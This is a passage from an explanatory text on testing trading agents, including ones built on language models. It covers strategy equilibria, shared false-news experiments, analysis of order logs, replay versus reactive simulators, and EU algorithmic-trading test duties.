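| 0.7 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 29.9 | – | 7.9 |

If everyone bids 0.3, nobody gains by switching to 0.5 or 0.7. This is an equilibrium only among these three strategies, since a bidder might still do better with 0.2 or with a rule that reacts to earlier prices. Wellman and colleagues also tested a bid of 0.4 against two bidders at 0.3. It earned about 50.5, so switching to 0.4 would not have helped either.

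In a market full of copies of one agent, large regret means that a rival could enter and earn much more than the copies do. A tester cannot learn this from the copies' efficiency, because it is measured without the rival. Comparing the copies' profits before and after the rival enters would show how much of the rival's gain comes from the copies.

The number of mixes grows quickly. With four strategies and 22 traders whose positions are assigned at random, there are 2,300 mixes. Running each one ten times under the rules that Struski and colleagues used could require 34.5 million decisions. Checking one candidate equilibrium takes far fewer decisions. If all 22 traders use the same agent, the tester needs to run only that market and the three in which one trader switches to a different strategy, which takes at most 60,000 decisions.

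Ten runs per mix would probably be too few, though. When Wellman and colleagues analysed 100 random auction games, 100 simulations per mix still produced many false equilibria, which gradually disappeared as the number of simulations rose to 1,000 per mix. Cliff notes that a strategy's profit can change whenever its rivals adapt, so an equilibrium can also lose its relevance if traders keep adapting.

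*FinEvo* (2026) brings language models into such a population, where trading strategies compete and evolve together. Agents based on language models consistently ranked above many others. Most agents still lost money in a test on one day of real market data, so a high rank did not guarantee a profit.

### Shared shocks and order logs

A tester can find out whether an agent is safe to run alongside copies of itself by starting with a market of noise traders and replacing more and more of them with the agent. At each stage, all the copies receive ordinary news in one set of runs and the same false report in another. Ross and colleagues used this design in their experiment with misleading commentary.

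The choice of market-level statistic affects what such a test can detect. In that experiment, the gap between price and fundamental value exposed the problem in all three models, but volatility was less reliable. It rose with the models' share of the market even when the commentary was harmless, and false commentary changed it less for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for the other two models. A tester who watched only volatility could have judged Sonnet the safest of the three, even though its orders pushed the price the wrong way more often than the other models' orders did.

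Order logs can show which agents acted together and what each was responding to. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) analyses the logs of 3,505 accounts that language-model agents traded with real money in a 21-day cryptocurrency tournament. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' portfolios also rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 (no shared tokens) to 1 (identical holdings). The median account lost about half of its money, and 16% made a profit.

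The log also contains 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The agents took about 300,000 actions, or roughly 100 in an average ten-minute period. If even a fifth of those were sales from different accounts, independent sellers would meet the definition most of the time. To estimate how many cascades would occur by chance, one could move each account's trades to random times and count again.

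A log records what an agent did but not necessarily why. To test why, a tester can rerun a logged decision with one input changed. If a buyer agent bids the same amount when its value for the good falls from $3.25 to $1.50, it is probably not using that value. If an agent places a different order when only the sequence of news items changes, it may be responding to something irrelevant.

### Replayed data and simulators that react

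Many developers test trading agents by replaying historical data, which avoids having to invent the other traders. But the recorded orders stay the same whatever the agent does.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared replay with a simulation in which other traders respond. For the replay, they inserted a buy order into an hour of real orders for one stock. The order was twice as large as the quantity on offer at the best price, and they repeated the test 100 times, starting at different moments. The price jumped because the order used up the cheapest asks, then drifted back towards its historical path. So replay can show the immediate cost of using up the order book, but not how other traders would have responded.

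In the reactive simulation, the other traders were 100 programs that traded mostly at random but also kept an estimate of the share's value. Balch and colleagues ran it 100 times with a large buy order and 100 times without, using the same random seeds. This time the price settled at a new level. The programs that had sold to the large buyer held fewer shares and assigned a higher value to those they had left. Some programs also responded to the change in the best quotes.

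A lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better, but Balch and colleagues do not conclude that the reactive simulation is more realistic. The size of the effect depends on how they programmed the background traders. Nobody can settle the question directly in a real market either. Byrd and colleagues give the example of an order for a million IBM shares at ten o'clock on a particular morning. Nobody can both place the order and not place it, then compare the two days.

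ABIDES, the simulator used in both papers, allows that comparison in an artificial market by rerunning the same day with one order changed. It records every agent's actions on a common clock, whereas ordinary exchange data do not identify the traders. It can also delay each agent's orders by the time its calculations would take. A language model that needs several seconds to answer would then act on old prices, as it would on a real exchange. Given how badly GDX did once trading continued while it calculated, a test without such delays could greatly overrate a slow agent.

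### What European law requires before an algorithm trades

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets testing duties for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must make sure the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working under market stress. The firm must test the algorithm's behaviour away from live trading and check that it works with the venue's systems. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its use. Before live trading begins, the firm must also set limits, for example on the number of instruments and the size of orders.

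Once the algorithm is running, the firm must also test its systems every year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, block orders with extreme prices or sizes, and watch for market manipulation.

These duties mostly concern whether the agent stays under control. The duty to look for manipulation also covers part of the question about honesty, and the duty not to contribute to disorderly trading covers part of the question about copies. A firm cannot meet these duties by showing that its agent is profitable or traded in an efficient market.

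The regulation does not, however, require a test of how many similar agents would behave together. Each firm tests its own algorithm and has no access to its competitors' agents, which may run on the same language model. Doubling the number of messages shows whether a firm's systems can handle the load, but not whether the agents of a hundred firms would all sell on the same false headline. A firm can approximate a test of this by running copies of its own agent. A regulator or an exchange could test it better by giving many firms' agents the same scenarios and comparing their orders.

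Language models also complicate the duty to retest after a substantial update. The model's provider may change it while the trading firm's own code stays the same, and earlier test results may no longer apply. A firm can keep using the same version of the model, or rerun its tests whenever the provider changes it. These duties apply to investment firms, not to retail customers who connect an AI assistant to their own brokerage accounts.
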